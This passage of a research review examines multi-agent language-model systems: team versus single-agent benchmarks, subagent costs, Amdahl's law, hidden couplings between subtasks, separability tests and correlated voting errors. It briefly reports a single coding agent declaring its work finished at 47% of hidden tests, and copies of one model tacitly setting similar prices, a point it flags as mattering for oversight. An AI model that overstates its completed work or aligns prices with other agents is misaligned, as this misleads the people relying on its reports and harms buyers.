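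The regression picked the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations that Kim and colleagues had held out, compared with 20% expected from random choice and 54% for a rule based only on the model's capability. It predicted the actual success rates less well, explaining about 37% of the variation among configurations it hadn't been fitted to (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A much simpler version with only capability, tools and number of agents had an R² of 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination added very little.

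The held-out configurations also came from the same six benchmarks as the rest. When Kim and colleagues left out a whole benchmark, the regression did not predict success rates on it well. A developer could reasonably use the regression to choose an arrangement for a new model on a familiar job, but for a new kind of job, a small test of both designs would be safer.

The SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench results are also limited by sample size, since each configuration ran on only 20 tasks. The uncertainty in a single configuration's success rate is typically about 20 percentage points in either direction, so a difference of one or two points between a single agent and a team is too small to show which performs better. The study's most capable models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all more than a year old by December 2026. If saturation is real, newer models should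 benefit less from teams on the same tasks, although people will also give them harder tasks.

### The 17-fold error figure

The most widely repeated result from Kim and colleagues is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while centralized coordination limits this to 4.4 times. The first figure can't mean that an independent team gives 17 times as many wrong answers as a single agent, because single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks and no team can fail on more than 100%.

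The two numbers come from an analysis of the tokens in the agents' records and estimate how much extra work coordination failures between agents cause. Kim and colleagues also define a task-level measure, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, which is only about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates give similar or smaller ratios. Independent teams failed 63.0% of the time, 1.18 times as often as single agents, and centralized teams failed 53.7% of the time, almost the same rate as single agents.

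Agents do seem to benefit from checking each other's work. In teams with an orchestrator or a debate, factual errors were on average 22.7% less common than with a single agent, while in independent teams they were 4.6% more common. But the trace-level measure had no significant effect on success once the regression included the other measures, so the 17.2 figure is a poor guide to how reliable the final answer will be.

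### A good split and six automatic ones

Kim and colleagues used the same general arrangements for every task. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* that a designer who knows the task can do much better. They tested this with a financial puzzle they built for the purpose. Each problem contains a month of share prices for several companies and a list of different investors' purchases and sales. The agent has to work out the dates on which each investor could have reached a given profit or loss, then name the investor who could have done so first (or last).

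The baseline was self-consistency, in which one model answers the same question five times and the most common answer is used. With GPT-5, it solved 57.0% of the problems. An expert-designed system solved 96.5% for about the same money. In this system, one agent turned the problem into a structured description, and an ordinary program then started a separate chain of agents for each investor. In each chain, one agent extracted the relevant prices and another did the calculations from that short extract. The program itself compared the investors' dates and picked the winner.

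This task is nearly ideal for workers that don't communicate. One investor's profit doesn't affect another's, and each calculation needs only a few numbers from a large table. The designers knew this in advance because they had generated the problems. The 39.5-point gain can't all come from splitting the work, because the program also took over the coordination and the final comparison, which the baseline had to do in text. The gain also depended on the model's ability. The same design raised OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from 26.1% to 36.1% but didn't help GPT-4o, which still made too many retrieval and arithmetic errors.

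Jwalapuram and colleagues then tested six frameworks that design or select a team automatically. On the financial puzzle with GPT-5, two frameworks made a significant difference. One gained 4.3 points at 2.5 times the cost of self-consistency, and the other gained 6.0 points at 1.9 times the cost. On four established benchmarks, self-consistency usually did better than the frameworks, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The main exception was a set of very hard mathematics questions, on which the frameworks helped GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

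Many of the automatically designed teams were expensive versions of self-consistency. In the DyLAN framework with GPT-5, agents with different roles all agreed immediately in more than 90% of cases. Giving every agent the same role of "assistant" scored 54.4%, slightly better than the 53.4% for specialised roles. Another framework, AFlow, tests candidate workflows as it searches for a good one. Half of the 14 workflows it selected just ran one prompt three times and combined the answers.

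A framework can therefore give its agents different names and job descriptions without dividing the task in any useful way.

### How much time can a team save?

A team of agents may finish sooner than a single agent even if its answers are no better. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies Amdahl's law to such teams. This law, a standard result about computers with several processors, gives the maximum speed-up for a job that can only partly run in parallel.

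Suppose the ten-source report takes a single agent ten hours. Two of those hours go to planning and writing, which only one agent can do, and the other eight go to reading, which ten agents can share. With ten readers, the reading takes 0.8 hours and the whole job takes 2.8, about 3.6 times as fast as with one agent. More readers could shorten the reading further, but the two hours of planning and writing would remain, so the speed-up can never exceed five.

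If a share p of the work can run in parallel and there are s agents, the general formula is

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of work that can run in parallel | 5 agents | 10 agents | Limit with unlimited agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.6 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The law assumes that agents spend no time on coordination and share the parallel work evenly. If one of the ten sources takes 1.6 hours to read instead of 0.8, the other readers finish first and wait for the slow one. The job then takes 3.6 hours, and the speed-up drops from 3.6 times to 2.8 times, even if the total amount of reading stays the same. Engineers call such a slow worker a straggler.

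Mieczkowski and colleagues tested the law on language models by giving teams of one to five agents three coding projects: a library of mathematical functions, a data analysis and a program that draws an image. Each project had twenty subtasks and came in three versions. In the highly parallel version, eighteen subtasks were independent. In the mixed version, ten formed a chain in which each depended on the one before. In the highly serial version, sixteen depended on each other. The experimenters assigned the subtasks in advance, so the agents didn't have to negotiate over them.

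As predicted, teams gained most on the highly parallel projects, less on the mixed ones and almost nothing on the serial ones. Even on the highly parallel projects, the typical speed-up was only about 2.2 times, significantly below what the law allows. Teams using GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash accounted for most of the shortfall, while those using Claude Sonnet 4.6 were not significantly below the limit. In a second experiment, where agents had to choose their own subtasks, they also ran into familiar problems of distributed computing, such as conflicting changes and time lost to messages.

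Amdahl's law applies only to elapsed time. Ten readers splitting four hundred pages still have to read all of them, and each also has to read its instructions, so producing a report faster usually uses at least as many tokens as producing it slowly.

### Subagents with the newest models

Companies now train models to delegate, so older tests might underestimate what current teams of agents can do. Two comparisons from late 2026 used the built-in subagents of OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding tools or models, and both found that using subagents improved results slightly but cost much more.

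Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on building 50 web applications from written specifications. In the team version, a lead agent could hand parts of the work to up to five subagents at once. The score is the share of an application's tests that passed.

| Model and reasoning effort | Score: one agent | Score: team | Cost per app: one agent | Cost per app: team | Median time: one agent | Median time: team |
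|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | $1.22 | $3.07 | 12.4 min | 11.9 min |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% | 90.4% | $4.82 | $8.54 | 38.4 min | 27.6 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | $4.08 | $9.10 | 20.3 min | 26.6 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% | 93.2% | $23.77 | $122 | 74.7 min | 174.1 min |

Only the first difference in score, a gain of 7.3 points, is statistically significant. Raising the reasoning effort of a single Sol agent, instead of using a team, improved the score by 11.4 points, but it cost 1.6 times as much as the medium-effort team and took about three times as long. The team may still be the better choice for someone in a hurry. Vals AI ran each setup only once, and the uncertainty range for Opus at maximum effort runs from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 8.3.

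The time saved also varied a lot. At maximum effort, Sol's team was 1.4 times as fast as its single agent, about what Amdahl's law predicts for five workers when only 35% of the work runs in parallel. Opus's teams were slower than its single agents. Their lead usually wrote down how the application's parts should fit together, then sent out builders and testers in successive waves. This probably made the parts more consistent, but each wave had to wait for the previous one to finish.

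Most of the extra money was spent on rereading the same text. Every subagent had its own copy of the specification and its own working notes, and the system sent that text to the model again with each call. At maximum effort, Opus's subagents read a median of 224 million stored tokens per application, compared with 55 million for a single agent. In the ledger tests, splitting the work had the opposite effect, because each agent took only a few steps from a short note. The coding subagents worked for much longer, and several needed the same background.

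In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) looked more closely at where the gains come from. They asked agents to write whole programs and scored the programs on tests the agents couldn't see. On some tasks, the agents could also run the original program and compare its behaviour with that of their own version. In the team condition, the main agent decided whether and how to delegate.

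On randomly chosen tasks, subagents added about 1 to 5 percentage points at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. Lyu and colleagues found that, at equal cost, the single agent did as well as the team or better. The gains were larger on hard tasks where the original program was available, but much of this was because single agents stopped too early.

One of these tasks was to rebuild atlas, a tool for managing the structure of databases. A single GPT-5.6 Sol agent declared itself finished with a program that passed 47% of the hidden tests, while a team's program passed 77%. Lyu and colleagues then told a single agent to try all the original program's functions before it started and to check its own version against them at the end. This agent's program passed 75% at a fraction of the team's cost. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol worked longer without being told to and passed 88% alone. Adding subagents raised its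 score by only 2 points.

The team therefore did better on atlas mostly because it checked more. Both designs had the same information and four-hour limit, but the single agent's result was a misleading measure of what one agent could do. Before adding subagents, a developer should check whether a single agent is using its whole budget, and try asking it to verify more of its work.

Lyu and colleagues also ran three hard tasks on which neither design could stop early, with up to 20 hours of agent time. The teams eventually overtook the single agents at equal cost, unless the team's code broke. After many hours, the single agents kept making small edits to the same code with little improvement. Replacing an old conversation with a series of fresh ones sped up early progress in every comparison, as the theory of context limits predicts. On one of the three tasks, with GPT-6.1 Sol, the fresh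 conversations also finished clearly ahead.

The teams' code was also better organised, with more files and shorter functions. On a program that displays differences between files, a single agent wrote nearly everything in one file, and the team finished clearly ahead even at equal cost. Where the single agent divided its code into modules on its own, the team's lead was small or the single agent finished ahead. With only three long tasks, these patterns are suggestive at best. Confirming them would be expensive, because a long team run with GPT-5.6 Sol cost about $500 on average.

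### Removing subagents

Anthropic's multi-agent research system, which the company described in June 2025, did a lot to popularise subagents. A lead agent divided a question among parallel searchers, much as in the ten-source report. But according to Lyu and colleagues, Anthropic reported that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in the system's results. Anthropic also reported that most coding tasks had fewer parts that could run in parallel than research did.

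By October 2026, Anthropic was advising many of its business customers to use fewer subagents. Its *Building agents* (2026) recommends merging planners, subject-specific subagents and routers (agents that only decide where to send a request) back into one main agent. That agent can load a "skill", instructions for a particular kind of work, when a request calls for it, so it doesn't need every instruction in its context from the start. In comparisons at several companies, Anthropic found that this design often gave better results than either a single enormous prompt or a team of subagents, and often cost less and ran faster.

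One of the main reasons for splitting work is to keep irrelevant instructions out of an agent's context, and loading instructions on demand does this too. A single agent handling an invoice can leave the rules about returns unloaded, just as a subagent for invoices would. The single agent can also see the whole conversation with the customer, so no agent has to summarise it for another.

One company that used about a dozen specialist subagents behind a single customer service found that they slowed responses and made it hard to keep a consistent style. Cornelißen (2026), in *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab*, a German trade-press article on Anthropic's advice, adds that another customer's system ran roughly twice as fast after it was rebuilt. These reports are weaker evidence than a controlled test because the customers are unnamed and the reports come from Anthropic, which was helping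 them rebuild their systems. They are consistent with what Lyu and colleagues and Vals AI found.

Cornelißen also lists typical problems in large organisations. Several teams build overlapping subagents, add conflicting rules to a shared prompt, and test only their own part. Testing only the parts is worse than the one-prompt-at-a-time tuning that can get stuck in the company table, because nobody measures the overall result.

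Anthropic still uses subagents in its research system and recommends them when a single agent's performance measurably declines as its context fills up, when several tasks can run in parallel and their contexts can be discarded afterwards, and when one agent has trouble choosing among its tools or has conflicting instructions. It also recommends them for checking another agent's work and for holding permissions that the main agent shouldn't have.

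Anthropic objects to dividing subagents according to a company's organisation chart. Separate departments for invoices and returns may suit the staff, but a return can change what a customer owes, so two agents divided the same way will often need each other's information.

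## How can couplings between subtasks be found before the work is split?

People who do the work already know about some couplings. Any clerk who handles both invoices and returns, for example, could tell the designer that the two are linked. A hidden coupling is harder to deal with because whoever divided the task didn't know about it, and so wrote no instructions for it and didn't think to let the agents communicate.

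In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured the damage in programming. They paired requests for the same codebase and gave each request to a separate coding agent. In some pairs, the requests call for competing changes to the same code, though a programmer who knows about both can satisfy both. In the others, the two pieces of new code must work together. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests.

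| Arrangement | Competing changes | Pieces that must fit together |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents, each told that another exists | 26% | 60% |
| Two agents with a message channel, each shown the other's request | 56% | 83% |

Knowing that another agent existed made no significant difference. With a message channel but without the other agent's request, agents reached only 20% on competing changes and 63% on pieces that must fit. Seeing the request recovered most of the loss, but the agents were also told to solve the two problems together, and on competing changes they used 2.7 times as many tokens as one agent. Six combinations of open models and coding tools showed the same drop, on average from 60% to 19% for competing changes and from 72% to 53% for pieces that must fit.

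### Kinds of coupling

Couplings come from several places, and some are much easier to notice than others.

| Kind | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shared resource | Ten agents query a service that answers 100 requests a minute | Each agent gets only what the others leave |
| Shared file or interface | One agent changes an invoice field from dollars to cents while another adds up the old field | The code runs, but the totals are wrong |
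| Joint constraint | Two chapters share a limit of 5,000 words | Every page added to one has to come out of the other |
| Unstated assumption | One agent takes "last quarter" to mean the calendar quarter, another the company's fiscal quarter | The figures look comparable but aren't |
| Common cause of error | Two checkers run on the same model | Both miss the same mistake |

A coupling that causes a merge conflict is less dangerous than one that doesn't, because version-control software reports the conflict. In 58% of the cases where Mediratta and colleagues' agents failed on competing changes, each agent's code passed its own tests but no combination of the two worked. Nearly all of those cases produced a merge conflict. When the pieces had to fit together, the code merged without conflict in 53% of the failures, but the halves didn't match in a name, the inputs of a function or the shape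 of the data.

The best-known case against splitting coding work is mainly about unstated assumptions. In jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Walden Yan, a co-founder of the company behind the coding agent Devin, compares a split task to a game of telephone in which critical information gets lost. Yan's example is a clone of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which a bird flies through gaps between pipes, with one agent making the pipes and another the bird. The request doesn't specify how large the bird is or how fast it falls, so each agent decides for itself, and the first may make gaps that the second's bird can't fly through. Yan concludes that a single agent with well-managed context often does better.

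The argument is strong for work full of small choices that nobody writes down. *CooperBench* (2026) gives it some support. Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded only 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent with the same workload, partly because agents had wrong expectations about their partners. But one line about the bird's size would settle it for both agents without any messages, though a designer can write this line only after noticing that the size matters. Asking each agent, before it starts, to list the choices its instructions leave open would probably expose some of them, but not those the agent doesn't recognise as choices.

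### Cutting where the links are weak

Almost everything affects everything else a little, so a designer needs to know which links are weak enough to ignore. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist Herbert Simon (1962) describes a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Its rooms have well-insulated walls, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the differences within each room even out in hours, while those between rooms take days.

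A matrix can show the rates of heat flow between cubicles, with cubicles in the same room next to each other. The large numbers then form square blocks along the diagonal, and the rest are zero or tiny. Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run. Over the long run, the others affect it only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough.

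An agent system that splits work into weakly linked parts needs little communication, and a summary can convey most of what the agents need to share. Two agents working on such parts can safely ignore each other for an hour, but their work may still become inconsistent over a week, which is a reason to combine results more often in long projects.

Simon thought nearly decomposable systems were a vanishingly small share of all conceivable systems but common in nature, because most things are only weakly connected with most other things. He also suggested that they may only seem common because people fail to notice other kinds of systems. He pointed out that an outline has no place for detailed relations between a subpart of one part and a subpart of another, so these tend to get lost. The same is true of a task list for subagents, which has entries for chapters two and five but none for the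 definition in chapter two that a calculation in chapter five relies on.

Simon's other example is a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. Someone trying combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to about 500, because each dial can be solved separately. A subtask's own tests work like these clicks by indicating when that part is correct, although the merge failures show that this indication can be wrong.

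*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) gives a rule for deciding where to divide a system. Its example is a program that indexes a list of lines, such as book titles. The program forms every rotation of each line's words and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order, so that a reader can look up a title by any word in it.

Most programmers would divide this program into steps that read, rotate, sort and print the lines. All four parts then depend on exactly how the computer stores the lines, so if the storage format changes, every part has to change. In Parnas's preferred division, one part handles the storage, and the others call it to get, say, the third letter of the second word in line five. A new format then affects only that part. Both divisions could produce an identical finished program, but the second lets the programmers start working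 separately much sooner because they have less to agree on.

Parnas therefore recommends first listing the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, then giving each part of the program one of them to hide from the rest. A pipeline with a researcher, a writer and a fact-checker divides the work by steps, which Parnas considered almost always wrong. For the ten-source report, one agent, or better a small program, could own the table of figures and accept a new figure only if it comes with a currency, a year and a page number. The ten readers would then not need to agree on how to store figures.

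The support for the rule is mostly judgement and a program small enough to write in a week or two. The rule also assumes that the designer can predict which decisions will cause trouble, and the designer can't apply it to decisions they haven't noticed making.

### A test for separability

The payoff provides an exact definition of when two subtasks don't interact. Let a and a′ be two things the first agent could do, and b and b′ two things the second could do. The subtasks are separable if

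u(a′, b′) − u(a′, b) − u(a, b′) + u(a, b) = 0

for every choice of a, a′, b and b′, whatever the state of the world.

Suppose one agent can add a chart to its chapter and another can add a case study to its own. The report is worth 10 with both, 7 with only the chart, 8 with only the case study and 5 with neither. The test gives 10 − 7 − 8 + 5 = 0. The chart adds 2 and the case study adds 3 whether or not the other is included, so each agent can decide alone.

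Now suppose two agents each record half of a company's invoices, and each can write dates with the day first or the month first. The combined file is worth 10 if the formats match and 2 if they don't. The test gives 10 − 2 − 2 + 10 = 16. When one agent switches format, the file's value rises by 8 if the other agent has already switched and falls by 8 if it hasn't.

To see why zero is the right value, pick any pair of reference actions a₀ and b₀. If the test always gives zero, then

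u(a, b) = [u(a, b₀) − u(a₀, b₀)] + u(a₀, b)

The bracket depends only on a and the last term only on b, so the payoff is a sum of two parts and each agent can maximise its own.

With amounts instead of yes-or-no choices, the same test measures how strong a coupling is. In the earlier example of two agents writing neighbouring chapters, the payoff was

u = 2θ₁a₁ + 2θ₂a₂ − a₁² − a₂² − 2q·a₁a₂

where θᵢ is the richness of agent i's source, aᵢ is how far its chapter exceeds the standard length and q is the coupling. Everything except the last term cancels, leaving −2q(a₁′ − a₁)(a₂′ − a₂). If both agents lengthen their chapters by one unit, the test gives −2q.

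A result other than zero doesn't always mean that the agents need to coordinate. Suppose a report's value is the quality of one part multiplied by that of the other. The first part's quality can be 1 or 2, and the second's can be 1 or 3. The test gives 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2, yet each agent should aim for the higher quality whatever the other does. *A Surrogate-Assisted Variable Grouping Algorithm for General Large Scale Global Optimization Problems* (2021) covers such cases with a weaker definition, under which one variable is separable from another if its best value doesn't depend on the other. This is closer to what a designer wants to know, but checking it requires finding the best action several times.

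Engineers who optimise functions with thousands of variables use the difference test to sort the variables into groups that they can handle separately. Testing 1,000 variables pair by pair takes 499,500 comparisons. *A Fast Differential Grouping Algorithm for Large Scale Black-Box Optimization* (2019) proves that the same equation holds for whole sets of variables, so an engineer can change half of them at once and test smaller sets only if there is an interaction. According to *An Enhanced Differential Grouping Method for Large-Scale Overlapping Problems* (2024), a method that repeats this step needs on the order of N log N comparisons for N variables, or about 10,000 comparisons for 1,000 variables. A designer with forty subtasks could do the same, but two couplings of opposite sign could cancel out and be missed.

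Two subtasks can also pass the test but be linked through a third. *An Enhanced Differential Grouping Method* gives the function (x₁ − x₂)² + (x₂ − x₃)², in which x₁ and x₃ don't interact directly, but both should match x₂. Likewise, chapters one and three may be connected only because both use chapter two's definitions. If the author of chapter two changes a definition to suit chapter one, chapter three has to change too.

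### Mapping the dependencies

Running every combination takes a lot of work, so designers usually begin by writing down the couplings they know. A common tool for this is the design structure matrix, which *Design and Structure Matrix (DSM)* traces to a 1981 publication by Don Steward. Every task has one row and one column. As *Design Structure Matrices Tutorial* explains, the marks in a task's row show which tasks' output it needs, and the marks in its column show which tasks need its output. This example is for a small program that tracks expenses.

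| Needs output from: | Storage | Import | Totals | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Storage** | – | | | |
| **Import** | × | – | | |
| **Totals** | × | | – | × |
| **Report** | | | × | – |

Once the storage is finished, separate agents can work on the import and the totals in parallel, because neither depends on the other. The totals and the report depend on each other (say, because the report determines which currencies to add up), so they should go to one agent or to two that can talk. The mark above the diagonal, in the totals row, is a warning that an earlier task depends on a later one. *A Model-Based Method for Organizing Tasks in Product Development* (Eppinger, Whitney and colleagues, 1993) used such matrices to look for better ways to order the tasks in complex design projects.

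Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Parallelism Pays Off*, automated this for coding agents. Before any agent writes code, a language model plans the project and lists which functions and classes each file will define and which other files it will use. A program turns the list into a weighted matrix, in which a link is heavy if one file defines things that the other needs. It then looks for a division P of the files among agents that keeps

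T(P) = W(P) + α·C(P)

small. W is the time taken by the longest chain of work that has to happen in order, C is the total weight of the links between different agents' files, and α sets how much those links count. One agent for everything makes C zero but W large, and one agent per file does the opposite. Files that nearly everything depends on, such as a list of constants, get an agent of their own. Each file starts as soon as the files it depends on are finished.

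On 18 projects based on real software libraries, this system passed an average of 34.1% of the tests, compared with 20.1% for a single agent. It also took about half the time and cost 35% less. A system with one agent per file and no such plan passed 23.3% and cost 60% more than the single agent. All three used the small model gpt-5-mini. The one-agent-per-file system also lacked the scheduling, so comparing the two multi-agent systems doesn't isolate the effect of the grouping. Gains over the single agent were larger on projects with more links per file. But if almost every file depends on almost every other, the program puts them all in one group and the system works like a single agent.

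A coupling can be easy to handle once it is known. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) tested the dollars-and-cents case from the table of couplings, in which one agent renames a field and changes its unit while another writes code that adds up the old field. With no coordination, Claude Opus 4.8 failed in all 15 runs, as the code merged cleanly but failed the final check. A vague warning that a teammate might be editing a file didn't help in any run. All 15 runs succeeded when a planner told the second agent exactly what would change and merged the first agent's work first. But people had to tell the planner which files each task would change and which interfaces it relied on. Muku leaves automating this step to later research.

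*Introduction to DSM* describes tasks with no marks between them as not interacting, at least for the type of relation that the matrix records. The tasks may still be coupled in another way. For example, a matrix of imports would not show that two files define "last quarter" differently.

### Trial runs and their limits

A designer can look for unrecorded couplings by changing one part of a task and checking whether the best choice elsewhere changes too. For example, if two agents are each writing a chapter, adding a chart to one chapter shows only how much the chart is worth alongside the current version of the other. The designer has to repeat the comparison after changing the other chapter, which makes four combinations in all.

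Language models make this harder because the same instructions produce different results from run to run. If scores have a standard deviation of s and the designer runs each combination n times, the standard error of the test is 2s/√n. With scores out of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, reducing the standard error to 1 takes 400 runs of each combination, or 1,600 in total. Even then, a coupling worth 2 points would be barely detectable. A coupling as strong as the one between date formats would show up within a few runs, so trial runs are a sensible way to catch the worst cases.

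Even methods for ordinary functions need a threshold below which they treat a result as zero. *An Enhanced Differential Grouping Method* notes that a fixed threshold often puts variables in the wrong groups, and that a later method does better by adjusting the threshold to the size of the function's values and the number of variables.

No finite set of trials can prove that two subtasks are independent, unless it covers every possible case or the designer already knows the general form of the payoff. Otherwise, some payoff function will fit all the results and still have a coupling in a case the designer didn't test. *Incremental Recursive Ranking Grouping for Large Scale Global Optimization* (2022) gives an example with a function of two variables. If the best value of the first variable is the same at two settings of the second, the variables are only "possibly separable", because the best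 value might be different at a third setting.

This can happen with the invoice dates. Suppose the program that joins the two halves infers the date format from the numbers. It reads 25/03 correctly whichever format an agent chose, because there is no 25th month. A designer who tests the system on invoices from the last week of March will therefore find no coupling between the agents' formats. The coupling appears on 3 April, which could be written as 03/04 or 04/03, because the program can't determine which format was used. Of the 365 dates in an ordinary year, 132 are ambiguous in this way.

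Testing random samples of jobs makes a designer less likely to miss a coupling, but doesn't rule it out. A coupling that affects 3% of jobs has about a 5% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 100. The test must also hold for every setting of the other subtasks. For example, two agents' changes may clash only when a third agent has switched on some feature, so a designer who tests the pair with the feature off will miss the clash.

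Blocking access works better than running trials where it's possible. If two agents share no files, accounts or quotas, the designer knows without trials that they can't compete for these resources. Their subtasks can still be coupled through assumptions and shared mistakes.

### What a missed coupling costs

The example of the two chapters shows how much a designer can lose by overlooking a coupling. If the designer thinks the lengths don't interact and sets q to zero, the best rule appears to be aᵢ = θᵢ, so each agent writes as much as its own source deserves.

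With aᵢ = θᵢ and a correlation of r between the two sources, the rewards average 4, the costs of the two lengths average 2 and the cost of the interaction averages 2qr. The agents therefore earn

4 − 2 − 2qr = 2(1 − qr)

Fully informed agents earn 2(1 − qr)/(1 − q²). Agents unaware of the coupling earn a fraction 1 − q² of that, whatever r is. Agents who know about the coupling but don't communicate use the best separate rule found earlier, aᵢ = θᵢ/(1 + qr), and earn 2/(1 + qr), which is a fraction (1 − q²)/(1 − q²r²) of what fully informed agents earn.

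| Coupling q | Unaware, any r | Aware, r = 0 | Aware, r = 0.5 | Aware, r = 0.9 | Aware, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 80% | 94% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 19% | 24% | 55% | 100% |

At q = r = 0.9, agents unaware of the coupling get 19% of the fully informed value, while silent agents whose rules allow for it get 55%. Better instructions account for the whole 36-point gap. Suppose both sources are rich, with θ₁ = θ₂ = 1. The unaware agents each go a full unit over the standard length and earn 0.2. The aware agents each expect the other to have a rich source too, so they go only 0.55 over and earn 1.05, almost exactly what informed agents would earn.

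When the sources are unrelated (r = 0), knowing about the coupling doesn't improve the rules that agents follow without communicating, because neither agent can guess what the other will do. The knowledge is still useful because the designer can then let the agents communicate.

Missing a coupling is therefore most wasteful when the agents see nearly the same information, because better instructions alone could have prevented most of the loss.

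### Copies of one model

Agents that run on the same model often act alike without any contact. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents had to build a game together. They all came online at the same moment, and 18 of them created a code branch called "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

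The more serious case involved a job queue with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and each started a program that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Requesting this often might have worked well for a single agent, but the queue became nearly useless when all of them did it. The two-chapter example has the same problem, since both agents write too much because neither allows for the other.

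Anthropic explains that agents differ only in their context, scaffold and model. When these are similar, agents make similar decisions, and if one makes a mistake, the others probably will too. Agents in ordinary use should vary more, since they have different histories and often different makers. The tendency to make similar decisions also leads agents to set similar prices without agreeing to, which matters for oversight.

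Using the same model therefore couples subtasks even when they share nothing else. A designer can't tell from testing one agent whether thirty will overload a queue, because the damage depends on how many make the same choice.

Similarity helps when agents need to make the same choice. Two copies of one model will probably pick the same date format without instructions, just as they picked the same branch name. Similarity hurts when agents need to choose differently, so the designer can give each one something of its own, such as a number to include in its branch name or a random waiting time before it tries the queue again. Agents can follow these rules without exchanging messages. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on such conventions, but adds that this depends on their instructions and on how inclined the model is to cooperate.

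### Voting when errors are shared

Shared mistakes also limit how much a designer gains from asking several agents the same question. The calculation for a million moves of the Towers of Hanoi was based on the assumption that wrong answers were independent. Anchan and Sen show how dependence between wrong answers affects a majority vote.

Let ε be the chance that one agent is wrong, with ε below one half. In the simplest model, called a common shock, all N agents give copies of a single answer with probability ρ. Otherwise they answer independently. The correlation between any two agents' errors is then exactly ρ. The majority can be wrong in two ways:

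- With probability ρ, the agents share one answer, which is wrong with probability ε. This contributes ρε, and more votes don't help.
- With probability 1 − ρ, the agents are independent, and the majority is wrong only if more than half of them make separate mistakes. The chance of this shrinks towards zero as N grows.

The total is

ρε + (1 − ρ)·P(more than half of N independent agents are wrong)

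so the error rate can never fall below ρε. The table uses an illustrative case from Anchan and Sen, with ε = 5.5% and ρ = 0.12.

| Votes | Majority wrong if errors are independent | Majority wrong with a common shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0.87% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 0.15% | 0.79% |
| 9 | 0.005% | 0.66% |
| No limit | 0% | 0.66% |

Five votes get most of the benefit. With nine, a designer who assumes the votes are independent would expect about one error in 19,000 questions, but the actual rate is about one in 150.

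The floor of ρε applies only if the errors really come from a common shock. Agents can have the same correlation for other reasons, for instance because some questions are harder than others. Suppose each question has its own failure rate p, and the agents' errors are independent once p is fixed. A very large vote then fails on the questions where p is above one half and succeeds on those where it is below. Across questions, p has mean ε and variance ρε(1 − ε). From these two facts alone, Anchan and Sen prove that the share of questions on which a very large vote fails is at most

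ρε(1 − ε) / [ρε(1 − ε) + (½ − ε)²]

In the example, this is 3.1%, more than four times the floor under a common shock. The vote would do this badly if the agents were wrong slightly more than half the time on about 3% of the questions and about 4% of the time on the rest. At the other extreme, p might vary but never reach one half, and then a large enough vote would remove nearly all errors. (The vote may also do better than the formula if wrong agents give different wrong answers.)

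The bound helps a designer decide whether to spend money on a vote or on letting one agent think for longer. If that agent would still fail on more than 3.1% of questions however long it thought, a large enough vote is better, whatever causes the correlation.

A designer can estimate ρ, the correlation between agents' errors, using only a set of questions with known answers. At an error rate of ε = 5.5%, two independent agents would both be wrong on about 0.3% of the questions, while two agents with ρ = 0.12 would both be wrong on about 0.9%. Because this difference is small, the designer needs thousands of questions to measure it well, and the estimate holds only for questions like those in the set.

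## What lies between no coordination and a full central plan?

A designer who has found a coupling can deal with it without giving the whole job to one planner. One line of instructions is enough to keep two agents from using different date formats, and a limit on requests would probably have kept the overloaded job queue usable. The table lists five intermediate arrangements, with the coupling each handles well and the situation in which it fails.

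| Arrangement | Coupling it handles | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Interface fixed in advance | Parts must fit together, and the designer knows where they meet | The agreed interface turns out to be wrong halfway through |
| Budget or internal price | Agents draw on the same limited resource | Agents need particular things from each other, not just a fair share |
| Passing exceptions up | Parts rarely affect each other, and a worker can tell when they do | The worker doesn't recognise the exception |
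| Planner with workers | The right division of the job changes as the work goes on | Workers produce results faster than the planner can read them |
| Shared message board | Agents discover couplings that nobody foresaw | There are more messages than any agent can read |

### Interfaces

An interface is an agreement about what one part of the work will supply to another. It might specify a function's name, its inputs and the units of its result. Agents that keep to the interface can change everything else about their own parts without telling anyone, as in Parnas's preferred design for the index program, but somebody has to know in advance where the parts connect.

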